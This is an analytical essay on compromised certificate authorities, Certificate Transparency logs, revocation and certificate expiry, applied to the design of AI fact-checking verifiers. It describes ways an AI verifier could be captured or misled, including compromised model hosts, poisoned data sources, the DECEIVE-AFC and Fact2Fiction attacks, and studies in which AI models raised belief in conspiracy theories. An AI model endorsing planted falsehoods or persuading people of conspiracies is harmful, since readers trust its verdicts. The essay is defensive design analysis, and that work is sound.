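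The group sold other criminals the use of the certificates. From at least May 2025, customers could upload malware to its website, SignSpace, and get it back with a valid signature. In February 2026, the group began giving them access to ready-made virtual machines instead. Customers paid thousands of dollars and waited in a queue that gave priority to those on more expensive plans.

One customer of Fox Tempest's signing service, a group that Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, used it to sign fake installers for Microsoft Teams. The group bought advertisements that led people searching for Teams to a fraudulent download page. The fake installer opened a backdoor into the victim's computer, and in some cases the group then deployed Rhysida ransomware. Microsoft connects the service with attacks on hospitals, schools, governments and financial firms in several countries.

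Each certificate was valid for only 72 hours. A short lifespan limits how long a stolen certificate can be used, but it offers less protection against someone who can keep getting new ones. Microsoft's records of the SignSpace website span 341 days. If the group had spread 1,000 certificates evenly over that period, about nine would have been valid on any given day (1,000 × 3 ÷ 341).

Microsoft's investigators began tracking Fox Tempest in September 2025, about four months after the group's service started. They disrupted it in May 2026 and revoked over a thousand certificates. Microsoft also ran the signing service that the group had deceived, and its account describes the group's business in much more detail than the identity check that failed. It does not explain how hundreds of accounts controlled by one group passed the check, or indicate whether anyone at Microsoft had looked for links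 between them.

### The corresponding parts of an AI verifier

An AI verifier has parts that do similar jobs to those of a certificate authority, and an adversary could capture them in similar ways. Incidents described earlier support two of the four comparisons below, though neither AI case involved a break-in. The other two are inferences from how such systems work.

| Captured part of the CA | Part of an AI verifier | Basis for the match |
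|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar's signing servers | Model host: the servers that run the model and store its verdicts | Inference |
| Comodo's partner | Outside data supplier: search engines, databases and websites | Documented for a false source: DuckDuckGo's answer that Trump had died of rabies |
| DigiCert's support portal | Operator tools: staff pages for reviewing or changing verdicts | Inference |
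| Microsoft's identity check | Input check: tests of where a submission or source comes from | Documented for a forged source: Meta AI's attribution of a false story to *Le Point* |

An intruder on the model host could change the model's instructions so that it endorsed particular claims, or could publish verdicts without running the model at all. If the host also kept the only record of past verdicts, its operator, like DigiNotar, would be unable to show which ones were genuine. False verdicts would probably be harder to find than false certificates. DigiNotar could compare its certificates with its customers' orders, and a certificate for the CIA was plainly wrong. An operator has no record of what each verdict should have been, and a planted verdict can look like an ordinary mistake.

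The match between Comodo's partner and a data supplier is looser. Comodo had authorised its partner and given it an account, whereas DuckDuckGo's Search Assist found a fake news site on the open web. In both cases, a system endorsed a falsehood because it left the crucial check to somebody else. Smith suggested that Comodo look at each site's existing certificate. Similarly, the lack of news coverage should have made Search Assist doubt the story. A verifier that depends on a commercial search index or a database of fact-checks might also be affected if somebody broke into the supplier, but this is an inference.

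Operator tools deserve attention because designers may not think of them as part of the verifier. Suppose an operator lets people appeal against a verdict by uploading evidence, which an employee opens. An attacker could use the appeal to infect the employee's computer, as happened at DigiCert, and then use any button that changes a verdict or displays a customer's access key. Testing the model would not reveal the problem, because the model would have worked correctly throughout.

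Fox Tempest's method and the forged *Le Point* video both relied on a borrowed identity. The group's use of hundreds of accounts suggests a further risk for schemes that admit outside AI verifiers, such as X's programme for note writers. An adversary who passes the admission test once may be able to pass it many times under different names. The operator would then have to check each applicant and also look for connections between them.

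## Public logs that expose what a verifier has endorsed

Google had no way to see that DigiNotar had signed a false certificate in its name, and DigiNotar's own records were unreliable because the intruder had altered them. The break-in prompted Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list website certificates and that the CAs cannot edit. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) describes how it works in practice:

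1. The CA prepares a draft with all the information that the final certificate will contain, and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add the draft to its list soon. Chrome allows at most 24 hours.
3. The CA copies the promises into the certificate, signs it and delivers it to the website.
4. When a browser connects to the site, it rejects the certificate unless it carries enough promises. In December 2023, Chrome required promises from two logs, or from three if the certificate was valid for more than 180 days.
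5. The log adds the entry. Monitors download new entries and look for certificates that the owner of a web address did not request.

The log checks that the draft comes from a recognised CA, which keeps out junk, but it doesn't check whether the website's owner agreed to the certificate. A false certificate can therefore receive the promises it needs and work normally until somebody notices it. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a revised specification of the system, explains that the logs allow the people affected to detect mis-issuance but do not prevent it.

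The promises let CAs issue certificates without waiting for the log's next update. If a log published one update a day and CAs had to wait for it, a new website would wait 12 hours on average for its certificate. CAs had little reason to join, because logging does not stop an attacker from getting a certificate for the same name from another CA. Google got them to take part by planning to make logging a condition of Chrome's trust.

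### Proving that a log has not changed

A log's operator could be dishonest too, or an intruder could take over its servers. The logs therefore use a Merkle tree, a way of combining hashes so that one short hash depends on every entry. The operator computes a hash of each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash is left. This is called the root, and the log signs it. For eight entries, the tree looks like this:

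```
                    root
              /              \
          H1-4                H5-8
         /    \              /    \
      H1-2    H3-4        H5-6    H7-8
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     H1  H2  H3  H4      H5  H6  H7  H8
```

H3 is the hash of the third entry, H3-4 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined, and so on. Changing the third entry would change H3, H3-4, H1-4 and the root.

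Suppose someone has the third certificate and the signed root, and wants to know whether the certificate is in the log. The log sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: H4, H1-2 and H5-8. The reader then does the following:

- computes H3 from the certificate
- combines H3 with H4 to get H3-4
- combines H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4
- combines H1-4 with H5-8 to get the root

If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the tree. The reader can check this without seeing the other seven entries.

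A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose a monitor saved the root when the log had four entries. That old root was H1-4. To prove that the first four entries are still the same, the log sends one hash, H5-8. The monitor combines its saved root with H5-8 and checks that the result is the new root. If the operator had altered the second entry in the meantime, the new tree would contain a different H1-4, and the log would have no practical way to find a hash that made the sum come out right. (The proof is this short because four is a power of two. Going from three entries to eight takes four hashes.)

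Inclusion proofs stay small as the log grows, because each extra hash in a proof doubles the number of entries the log can hold. Thirty hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in total, are enough for a log of 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion). *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022) lists one section of a Google log with 1.46 billion entries, which would need 31 hashes.

### Logs that show different lists to different people

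These proofs only show that an entry belongs to a particular root. A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, one with a false certificate as its sixth entry and one with a harmless entry there. The operator could show the first tree to the victim of an attack and the second to the website's owner. Both would receive a properly signed root and valid proofs, and neither would notice this deception, called a split view, unless they compared roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't prevent split views, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

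In the original design, browsers would exchange roots with one another, a process called gossip. But browsers have no ordinary way to find one another, and Educated Guesswork reports no known browser that ever implemented gossip. Monitors can compare roots more easily, because they are services that run all the time.

In ordinary browsing, the browser checks that a certificate carries promises from logs to publish it, but doesn't check that the logs have published it. A malicious CA working with two or three malicious logs could obtain the promises even though the logs never publish the certificate. The browser could ask a log for an inclusion proof, but the request would show the log which website the user was visiting. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that over time these requests would reveal the user's browsing history.

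As a compromise, Chrome checks a small sample of connections afterwards. By default, it asks Google whether it has a record of a promise, using a query that doesn't identify the exact certificate. If Google should have a record but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate, the promises and the website's name. For users who choose enhanced protection, Chrome skips the query and uploads these details for the sampled connections. It doesn't run these checks for users who turn off its Safe Browsing feature.

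This helps more against larger attacks. Suppose Chrome sampled one connection in 10,000 (an invented rate). An attacker who used an unlogged certificate on 1,000 connections would have about a 90% chance of avoiding every check (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An attack as large as the one on DigiNotar's victims, whose browsers sent 654,313 queries about the false certificate, would trigger about 65 checks. But attackers who control the victims' network, as they seem to have done in Iran, might block the reports to Google, and even a report that got through would arrive after the victim had accepted the certificate.

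Educated Guesswork argues that if browsers trust the logs' promises, most of the benefit would remain if the logs signed and published certificates without Merkle trees. That seems right for the check a browser makes when it connects. But monitors still benefit from the trees, which let them prove that a log has deleted an entry rather than merely allege it.

### Certificates that contain their own proof

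A new kind of certificate, the Merkle Tree Certificate, would replace the promise to log a certificate with proof that it has been logged. The CA keeps a log of everything it issues and signs a root that can cover millions of certificates. The website then sends the browser an inclusion proof for its own entry, so the CA cannot issue a working certificate without logging it. Other organisations also sign the root after checking that the CA is running the log properly, and some may keep copies of the log. This would make a split view harder to arrange, because the attacker would have to deceive or recruit these organisations as well.

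The main motive for the change is that signatures able to resist quantum computers are larger than today's, and a browser has to download several of them with each certificate. Chrome and Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, were already testing the new certificates on real traffic when Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a timetable in February. Each new certificate in the tests had an ordinary one as a backup. Google planned to invite established log operators to start issuing the new certificates publicly in the first quarter of 2027, and to open a separate root program to other CAs in the third quarter. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that tests of unreleased AI models had revealed mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said that the weaknesses were not an immediate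 threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

Google is also exploring a way to publish the evidence that an applicant controls a web address. Readers of a log can currently see that a CA endorsed an applicant, but not whether the CA had good grounds. If the evidence were public, anyone could repeat the check.

### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare did not notice

A false certificate can sit in a correctly run log for a long time if nobody looks for it. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that translates web addresses into network locations for millions of devices. An attacker who could impersonate it could see which sites people were looking for and send them to fake ones. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1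 without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025.

All 12 certificates appeared in public logs, and they looked conspicuous. They named a fictitious company, TEST D.D., and web addresses such as test1.hr, most of which nobody had registered. Fina revoked five within about half an hour of issuing them. The other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months.

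The first public report was a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate was issued. Cloudflare received two more reports through its scheme for reporting security problems, on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both. It acted when the matter reached public mailing lists. *Incident Report* (Youfu Zhang, 2025), a message to one of these lists, gave the details of three certificates that were still valid. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning.

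Cloudflare was unusually well placed to catch the problem because it operates logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about certificates in their names. But the monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses like 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare also had not turned on alerts for all its own addresses, because it has so many legitimate certificates that the alerts would have overwhelmed its staff without better filtering.

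Fina said that the certificates were for internal tests and that somebody had entered the wrong address. It told Cloudflare that the private keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them. Cloudflare has no way to verify this, but it found no evidence of an attack. An attacker with the keys would also have needed to intercept traffic to 1.1.1.1 and find victims whose software trusted Fina. Windows trusted it by default, while Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not. The blog Unmitigated Risk criticises Microsoft for leaving its users exposed.

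Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be in a log. Fina's certificates would still have worked if it had left them out. The incident report that Perincic filed for Fina, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, disclosed that 33 other valid certificates, of a type used for payment services, were not in the logs. Microsoft had not closed this gap by March 2026, when *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026) listed an approved set of logs only as a future addition to its root program.

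Once people started looking, the logs let them find the certificates quickly. Cloudflare had a list of nine of them 15 minutes after declaring an incident. Within about a day, volunteers had found another certificate for 2.2.2.2, an Oracle address, along with Fina certificates for private network addresses and for names with spaces in them. Fina's routine checks had missed the test certificates because they sampled only certificates issued to customers.

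### Monitors that return incomplete lists

Most website owners cannot read the logs themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues estimated in *The Invisible Side of Certificate Transparency* that in 2018 an owner would have had to download about five million records (28 gigabytes) a day to cover even the smallest adequate set of logs. By 2022 there were about 15 million new records a day. Owners therefore rely on monitoring services, which index the logs and let people search them by name.

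Li and colleagues searched five of these services for certificates belonging to 6,000 websites. None returned a complete set for every site, and even their combined results were probably incomplete for some sites. Sun, Lin and colleagues report in *Certificate Transparency Revisited* that the services in these experiments missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates.

An attacker could exploit the gaps. One monitor, Entrust Search, was case-sensitive, although web addresses are not. A search for "www.facebook.com" would miss a false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm", which a browser would accept as Facebook's. Sun and colleagues built a program that runs the same searches on several monitors and compares the results. In a 52-day trial in 2020, mostly on randomly chosen sites, it helped them find 14 likely flaws in six monitors. They reported the flaws to the operators, and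 the monitors have presumably improved since. However, the comparison cannot reveal a certificate that every monitor misses.

### Software certificates without a log

Certificates for signing software have no comparable logging system. The CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and software makers agree on rules, discussed the idea with investigators of signed malware in October 2025. The forum's *2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025) record that criminals often get certificates from several CAs, and when one CA revokes a certificate, the others normally don't hear about it. A shared log would let CAs see when the same customer had gone to several of them. The main worry was privacy, since a public log could expose details such as a developer's personal email address.

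Logging was still on the working group's list of ideas at the end of that month, according to the minutes of CA/Browser Forum (2025). In June 2026, Microsoft proposed a different approach, in which it and the CAs would share information about abusive customers among themselves. CA/Browser Forum's *2026-06-11 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2026) record interest in that plan and do not mention a public log.

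A log would probably have helped against Fox Tempest, the group that deceived Microsoft's signing service. A firm whose identity the group had stolen could have found certificates it had never ordered, if it knew to look. The DigiCert theft would have been harder to spot, because customers had ordered the stolen certificates themselves and would have expected to see them in the log.

### Who would notice a false verdict?

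Laurie and colleagues note that a Merkle tree works for any kind of data, as long as the log has a rule about what belongs in it. The operator of an AI verifier could send each verdict to an outside log and attach the log's promise to the answer. Someone who later broke into the operator's servers could not erase or rewrite past verdicts without detection. The promise would have to cover the exact answer on the user's screen. Otherwise, because chatbots word their answers differently for different people, an operator could log one verdict and display another.

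Somebody would also have to reject verdicts that carried no promise. Browsers do this automatically for certificates, but a person reading a chatbot's answer has no such software. Programs that act on verdicts, such as an app built on OpenAI's media checks, could more easily discard any result without a promise. CAs accepted logging under pressure from the most popular browser, and it isn't obvious who could put the same pressure on chatbot companies.

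A harder problem is finding people to read the log. Cloudflare could tell that Fina's certificates were false without investigating, because it knew which certificates it had ordered, and it had a strong reason to care. For most factual claims, no one is in that position. If a verifier endorses a false figure for how long a plover's eggs take to hatch, no one has a list of correct verdicts to compare it with, and hardly anyone has a reason to look.

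Claims about who said or made something come closest to having an owner who can check them. When Meta AI attributed a false story to *Le Point*, the magazine could have recognised the mistake by searching its archive. Reuters could do the same for stories that carry its name, and a software company for packages presented as its work. Verdicts on these claims seem the best to log first, because the monitor's job would be almost as simple as Cloudflare's.

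People named in a claim also have a reason to check the log, and they often know whether the claim is true. Donald Trump's staff, for example, would have known that he had not died of rabies. But some of the people named have something to hide. If a website's owner disowns a certificate, the CA can test again who controls the address, whereas if a politician disputes a verdict about a bribe, the operator has to re-examine the evidence and may find that the verdict was right. A complaint should therefore lead to a new check, not automatic withdrawal.

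Finding the relevant entries would also be difficult. Certificate monitors missed many entries even though they only have to match names. A claim about JD Vance might instead call him "the vice president" or "the senator from Ohio who wrote a memoir". The DECEIVE-AFC attack already replaces names with descriptions to mislead the verifier's search, and the same wording would get past an alert for the name.

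Professional fact-checkers could look for false claims that have no owner, but they could read only a fraction of the entries. In the sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026, the chatbot called about 9,800 posts true, or roughly 166 a day. Assuming each check took two hours, keeping up with that sample alone would require nearly 60 people working full time. Fact-checkers would therefore have to concentrate on subjects that attract propaganda or fraud.

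Rival AI verifiers could read the whole log, judge each claim again and flag disagreements, much as Sun and colleagues compared monitors. But verifiers often disagree even when nobody has manipulated them. Two verifiers that are each right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes would disagree on about 95 of 1,000 claims (1,000 × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If an attacker promoted five false claims and got one verifier to endorse three of them, the total would rise to about 97 or 98, and somebody would have to find the three among them. The rival could also make the same mistake, as several chatbots did with the fake Ryanair photograph, and planted evidence on the open web could mislead every verifier that searches there.

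A pattern across many verdicts would give monitors more evidence than a single verdict. If a verifier's disagreements with its rivals cluster around one cryptocurrency or one government's policies, an attack becomes a more likely explanation than chance. An operator could do this analysis privately, but a public log would open it to people who have no interest in protecting the operator's reputation.

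The strongest reason to log verdicts may be that once somebody finds a bad one, others can search the log for related ones. In the rabies case, an investigator with a log of Search Assist's answers could have looked for every other answer that cited WKNA49, the fake news site, just as volunteers searched for Fina's other certificates. This works only if each entry includes the sources behind the verdict. It doesn't require an owner to watch the log every day, since anyone's discovery of one bad verdict is enough to start the search.

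### Private questions in a public log

People ask AI verifiers about medical advice, private photographs and documents from work, so the entries in a public log of verdicts would be sensitive. Removing the user's name would not always help, because a question about a rumour at a small school may identify the person who asked it. Certificate Transparency has less of this problem, since certificates are meant for public display and publishing them reveals fairly little. Its main privacy difficulty is how to query the log without revealing one's browsing.

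An operator could limit the public log to verdicts that are already public, such as Grok's replies on X and displayed Community Notes. These verdicts also reach the most people, so the limit would be less of a drawback than it seems. But the log would leave out private chatbot answers, where a manipulated verdict could mislead thousands of people one at a time.

For private answers, the log could store only a hash. If a dispute arose later, the user could produce the answer and prove that the verifier had given it. A reader could still uncover a short question by hashing likely questions and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, as long as only the user and the operator know the number. But monitors can't read hashed entries, so the log would preserve evidence for people who already suspected a problem without helping anyone discover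 one.

Publishing the full text also helps attackers, because a searchable log would give them a large supply of the kind of reasons that Fact2Fiction exploits. An operator could log the hash at once and release the text a few weeks later. The reasons would be less useful to attackers by then, but monitors would also start checking a few weeks late, when most of the audience for a false verdict had probably already seen it.

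## Withdrawing an endorsement after it has spread

Finding a false certificate in a public log does not stop anyone from using it. Its signature stays mathematically valid, so every browser that might encounter the certificate has to receive separate notice that the CA has revoked it. CAs and browser makers have tried several ways to deliver this notice, and attackers can get around most of them.

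### Lists, queries and soft fail

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, a signed file in which a certificate authority gives the serial number of each certificate it has revoked, the time of revocation and sometimes the reason. To check one certificate, a browser has to download the whole file. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the median certificate's list was 51 kilobytes and the largest list was 76 megabytes.

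The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaced the download with a query about a single certificate, which the CA's server answers with "good", "revoked" or "unknown". A service of this kind vouched for DigiNotar's false Google certificate. The answer is short, but the browser has to wait for it, with a median delay of 100 milliseconds in Firefox, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. The query also reveals to the CA which site the user is about to visit, and because it is usually unencrypted, anyone along the route can read it. Browsers may reuse an answer for days, so they can keep accepting a certificate after the CA has revoked it.

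Most browsers accept a certificate when they cannot find out whether it has been revoked, a behavior engineers call a soft fail. When Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate if it could not get the revocation information, and no mobile browser checked for revocation at all.

A soft fail keeps websites working when a CA's server breaks down, but it gives little protection against attackers who can divert a victim's traffic. An attacker must do that to use a false certificate for Google, and anyone who can do it can usually also block the browser's query to the CA. Refusing the connection when no answer arrives would close this gap. Browser makers objected that one CA's breakdown would then cut off all its customers' websites, and that its status servers would become attractive targets.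 Liu and colleagues replied that CAs could spread copies of the answers over many servers, and that failed connections might pressure unreliable CAs to improve.

The website can also fetch a recent answer itself and send it with the certificate, which is called stapling. This removes most of the delay and the privacy problem. But an impostor can leave the answer out unless the browser requires one.

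OCSP is in decline. Ristić (2025) reported in *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* that CAs no longer have to offer it and that Let's Encrypt, the CA that issues the most certificates, planned to end its OCSP service in May 2025.

### A complete list on the user's device

A browser that already holds a list of revocations can check whether a certificate has been revoked without querying a server. Google selects revocations for Chrome and distributes them as CRLSets, which covered 0.35% of revoked certificates in 2015. Mozilla puts the more recent figure at about 1%, or 35,000 out of four million.

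Firefox's system, CRLite, covers every revoked certificate that appears in the public transparency logs. It reached all desktop users with version 137 in April 2025. The certificate authorities' own revocation lists total about 300 megabytes, but CRLite downloads an average of only 300 kilobytes a day. Chrome's list covers far fewer revoked certificates and takes about 600 kilobytes a day.

CRLite saves this space by using filters, compact data structures that test whether an item belongs to a set. A small filter flags every revoked certificate, but also some good ones. Because the logs list the certificates that browsers will encounter, Mozilla can find these errors in advance and add a second filter that corrects them. Firefox can then correctly tell whether any covered certificate has been revoked, without revealing to anyone which site the user is visiting.

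Mozilla competes with Google, and its comparison is a little unfair to Chrome. If Google picks the revocations that matter most, 1% of the entries could provide much more than 1% of the protection. Mozilla replies that nobody can pick them reliably, because CAs give no reason for about half of all revocations and often use the available reasons ambiguously. This seems a good argument for including every revocation, now that doing so takes so few resources.

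Firefox updates its CRLite list every 12 hours. To keep a revocation from reaching a user, an attacker would have to block these updates from the moment the CA revoked the certificate, which is harder than blocking one query during the attack. But CRLite can't cover certificates that are missing from the logs, and it lists only certificates that CAs have already revoked. It would have accepted the false Google certificate until DigiNotar learned of it and revoked it.

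### How long a false certificate stays usable

Somebody has to detect a false certificate, the CA has to revoke it, and the notice has to reach the victim's browser. The certificate works until all of this has happened or until it expires, whichever comes first:

exposure = the smaller of (detection + revocation + delivery) and the certificate's lifetime

For DigiNotar's Google certificate, and a browser with CRLite if it had existed in 2011:

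- detection: 10 July to 28 August, 49 days
- revocation: 1 day
- delivery: up to half a day
- total: about 50.5 days

The certificate was revoked 50 days after it was issued, and detection took nearly all of that time. Better delivery of the revocation would have helped people whose browsers never received it, but it could not have reduced anyone's exposure to much less than 50 days.

The main attraction of expiry is that it works even if nobody has detected a problem. In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last only 160 hours, or 6.7 days, available to everyone. McPherrin (2026) presents them as a way to rely less on revocation in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. When Let's Encrypt issued the first one, Aas (2025) explained in *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* that these certificates would not include the address of a revocation list or an OCSP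 server.

Industry rules exempt short-lived certificates from revocation. Since 15 March 2026, certificates can last at most seven days to qualify. Let's Encrypt stayed some hours below the limit in case it made mistakes with dates, according to its forum thread *Questions regarding "Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025"*. It had once issued 90-day certificates that lasted one second too long.

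The lifetimes of other certificates are getting shorter too. Browsers used to accept lifetimes of up to 398 days. In March 2025, Ristić described a proposal from Apple to cut the maximum to 47 days by 2029, and the CA/Browser Forum has since agreed to it. Let's Encrypt is reducing its default from 90 days to 45.

The attack in Iran ran from 4 August until DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, so it is possible to estimate what each limit would have achieved:

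| Maximum lifetime | Latest expiry of the Google certificate | Days of the attack prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | August 2012 | 0 of 25 |
| 47 days | 26 August 2011 | 3 of 25 |
| 160 hours | 17 July 2011 | 25 of 25 |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that the attacker has only one certificate. If the attacker can keep getting new ones, as Fox Tempest did with its 72-hour certificates, the exposure lasts for as long as the attacker has access, plus one certificate lifetime.

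The 160-hour certificates are also optional. A website that chooses them limits the damage if someone steals its key, but an impostor applying for a false certificate in the website's name would choose the longest lifetime available. Only the general limit on certificate lifetimes constrains impostors, and it will still be 47 days in 2029.

### Signatures that outlive their certificates

Expiry offers much less protection for signed software. People install programs years after the developer signed them, and it would be a nuisance if every old program failed its check when the certificate expired. A timestamp authority therefore records when the developer signed the program. Windows goes on accepting the signature after the certificate expires, as long as the timestamp falls within the certificate's lifetime. The same rule applies to malware, so once criminals have signed and timestamped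 a malicious program, only revocation or a separate block can end the signature's validity. The formula above then has no upper limit.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, a paper at the NDSS security conference in 2026, measured how often CAs revoke such certificates. They examined 3.2 million malicious or unwanted Windows programs that carried signatures:

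- abused certificates of all kinds: 43,286
- issued by recognised CAs: 23,252
- of those, used to sign malware as well as or instead of adware and similar nuisances: 11,797
- of those, revoked: 2,072, or 17.56%

Most of the certificates that drop out at the second step were homemade or came with signatures copied from other files, and Windows warns users about both. The 17.56% rate is only for certificates that Windows would normally trust. A 2017 study of 111 certificates found a rate of 24.32%, but that sample is too small to show that CAs have become worse at this. When Zhao and colleagues tested the malware signed with certificates from recognised CAs, about 40% of it still passed Microsoft's signature check.

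Detection is slow here too. Malicious programs were first detected on VirusTotal, the malware-scanning service, an average of 51 days after they were signed. For stolen keys, the average was 66 days. These averages leave out malware that nobody has found yet, so the true delay is probably longer.

A CA that revokes a software certificate also has to choose the date from which the revocation applies. Signatures made before that date stay valid. Zhao and colleagues found that CAs had chosen too late a date for 322 of 1,354 revoked certificates, which left 2,792 malicious programs with valid signatures. The safest choice is the day the certificate was issued, which DigiCert chose after the theft of its certificates in 2026. But this also invalidates the signatures on any harmless software signed with the same certificate. Developers often don't notice that their key has been stolen and keep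 using it. In the study, 78% of stolen certificates were used to sign harmless programs after the theft.

CAs can no longer revoke some certificates. A CA has to sign its revocation lists, and Windows by default expects the signature to come from the same intermediate certificate that issued the software certificate. When that intermediate certificate expires, some CAs follow a European standard that requires them to destroy its private key, so they can't sign a new list. Zhao and colleagues call the certificates left behind "ghost certificates". They counted 3,789, or 39% of the abused certificates that CAs had not revoked. For 411 of them, the CA had gone out of business.

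One ghost certificate from 2016 was used to sign more than 60 harmless programs and then malware, including a program linked to the hacking group APT27. Windows blocks that program but still accepts other malware signed with the same certificate. Zhao and colleagues propose that Windows let a CA sign revocation lists with a separate key, so that an expired intermediate certificate would no longer matter.

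Revoking one certificate may not stop its owner either. After the certificate authority Sectigo revoked a malware group's first two certificates, the group used fake identities to obtain 16 more from Sectigo, which eventually revoked seven of them.

### Verdicts copied as text and screenshots

An AI verdict usually spreads as plain text or a screenshot. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a user who posted a comparison of two Indian states and defended it by replying with a screenshot of Grok's approval ("no agenda, just numbers talking"). Perplexity, another chatbot, also called the claim true but changed its answer when somebody reworded the question, and a screenshot of its first answer would look just as convincing after that change.

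Like timestamped malware, a copied verdict is still trusted after the verifier has changed its answer. Copied verdicts are harder to withdraw, because no software checks whether a screenshot is still valid. The validator did reject Nikon's revoked certificates once somebody made it check for revocation. Readers of a screenshot would have to ask the verifier again themselves, which is the work the verdict was meant to save them.

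Other AI systems may also copy a verdict but omit its most important part. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) simulated communities in which AI models wrote articles from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate material. In some runs, this material included the previous round's articles, and in others it included outside texts of the same length instead. By the fifth round, reusing articles had raised the share containing the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points, although the share endorsing it had fallen by 8.3 points. The models often attributed the claim to other people, which left all its details in place for the next writer.

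In a second test, Liu removed the false details from the earlier articles, but the models repeated the error about as often as before. They still received the error from outside sources, which supplied three false accounts for every correct one. That ratio is extreme, and the results varied between models and claims. But if real systems behave similarly, withdrawing a verdict will achieve little while the planted pages it relied on stay online.

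### What a wrong verdict does to belief

The experiment closest to a captured verifier is by He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. They asked 705 Americans how much they trusted a set of political headlines, on a scale from one to five. The participants then checked the same headlines with a chatbot that searched the web, began with a verdict and cited sources, and rated them again. Nobody told the chatbot to lie, but it sometimes made mistakes. The table shows the average change in trust in the two parts of the study:

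| Headline and verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| False headline called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True headline called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |

Endorsing a falsehood raised trust about half as much as endorsing a truth in the first study, and a quarter as much in the second. People may have noticed that the reasons for the wrong verdicts were weaker. Wrong rejections did more damage, which is a risk for anyone whose true story an adversary wants to discredit.

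The chatbot's mistakes were not a random sample, so the headlines may explain part of these differences. An attacker would choose the claim and prepare the evidence, which could make the endorsement more convincing than an accidental one. The researchers didn't test whether a later correction would restore the original level of trust.

An earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), is often cited for the harm that AI fact-checks can do. Its 2,159 participants were divided into groups that saw political headlines with human fact-checks, with verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, or, in the control group, alone. When the model labelled a true headline false, the share of people who believed the headline was 12.75 percentage points lower than in the control group. When the model rated a false headline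 as unsure, belief was about nine points higher. The experiment provides no direct evidence about false endorsements, because the model never labelled a false headline true, and the model is also long out of date.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on correction, with 3,996 participants across four studies. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI model then argued for or against the theory. In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory. A correction then lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than at the start. Ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by nearly the same amount, and correction reversed that increase too.

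Newer models could be more persuasive. In the fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points and Grok 4 by 20.9. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Corrections again reversed the increases.

The persuasion in these studies was much more intensive than a verifier's verdict. The models wrote between about 800 and 2,600 words per conversation, answered objections and, in most of the studies, were allowed to invent evidence. A captured verifier might write only two sentences. But people go to a verifier expecting an impartial answer, so its verdict may be more persuasive than its length suggests.

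The correction was also better than an operator could usually deliver, because it reached everyone who had been misled in the same session. Participants first had to confirm that they understood they had probably seen false claims. Then a new AI model, with a transcript of the whole conversation, rebutted the claims one by one. It argued against the theory as well as withdrawing the earlier statements, which may be why belief ended up below its starting point. Costello and colleagues measured belief immediately afterwards, so the reversal may not have lasted.

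A 2019 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, cited in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation but usually don't eliminate it. The experiments still suggest that an operator would have more trouble reaching the people who had relied on the verdict than persuading them.

### Expiry dates on verdicts

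An operator could give each verdict a date after which people should ask again. A second check often has better evidence, as it did with the fake Ryanair photograph once Full Fact had published its article. But if the planted pages are still online and nobody has rebutted them, the verifier may well endorse the same falsehood again, much as an attacker with access to a CA can get another certificate.

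The expiry date would also have to come very soon. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of people reading a post halves every 12 hours. Half of its eventual readers see it in the first 12 hours, and three-quarters within a day. By 160 hours, 99.99% have seen it, so a lifetime of that length, which would have stopped the DigiNotar attack, would do almost nothing for a post on social media.

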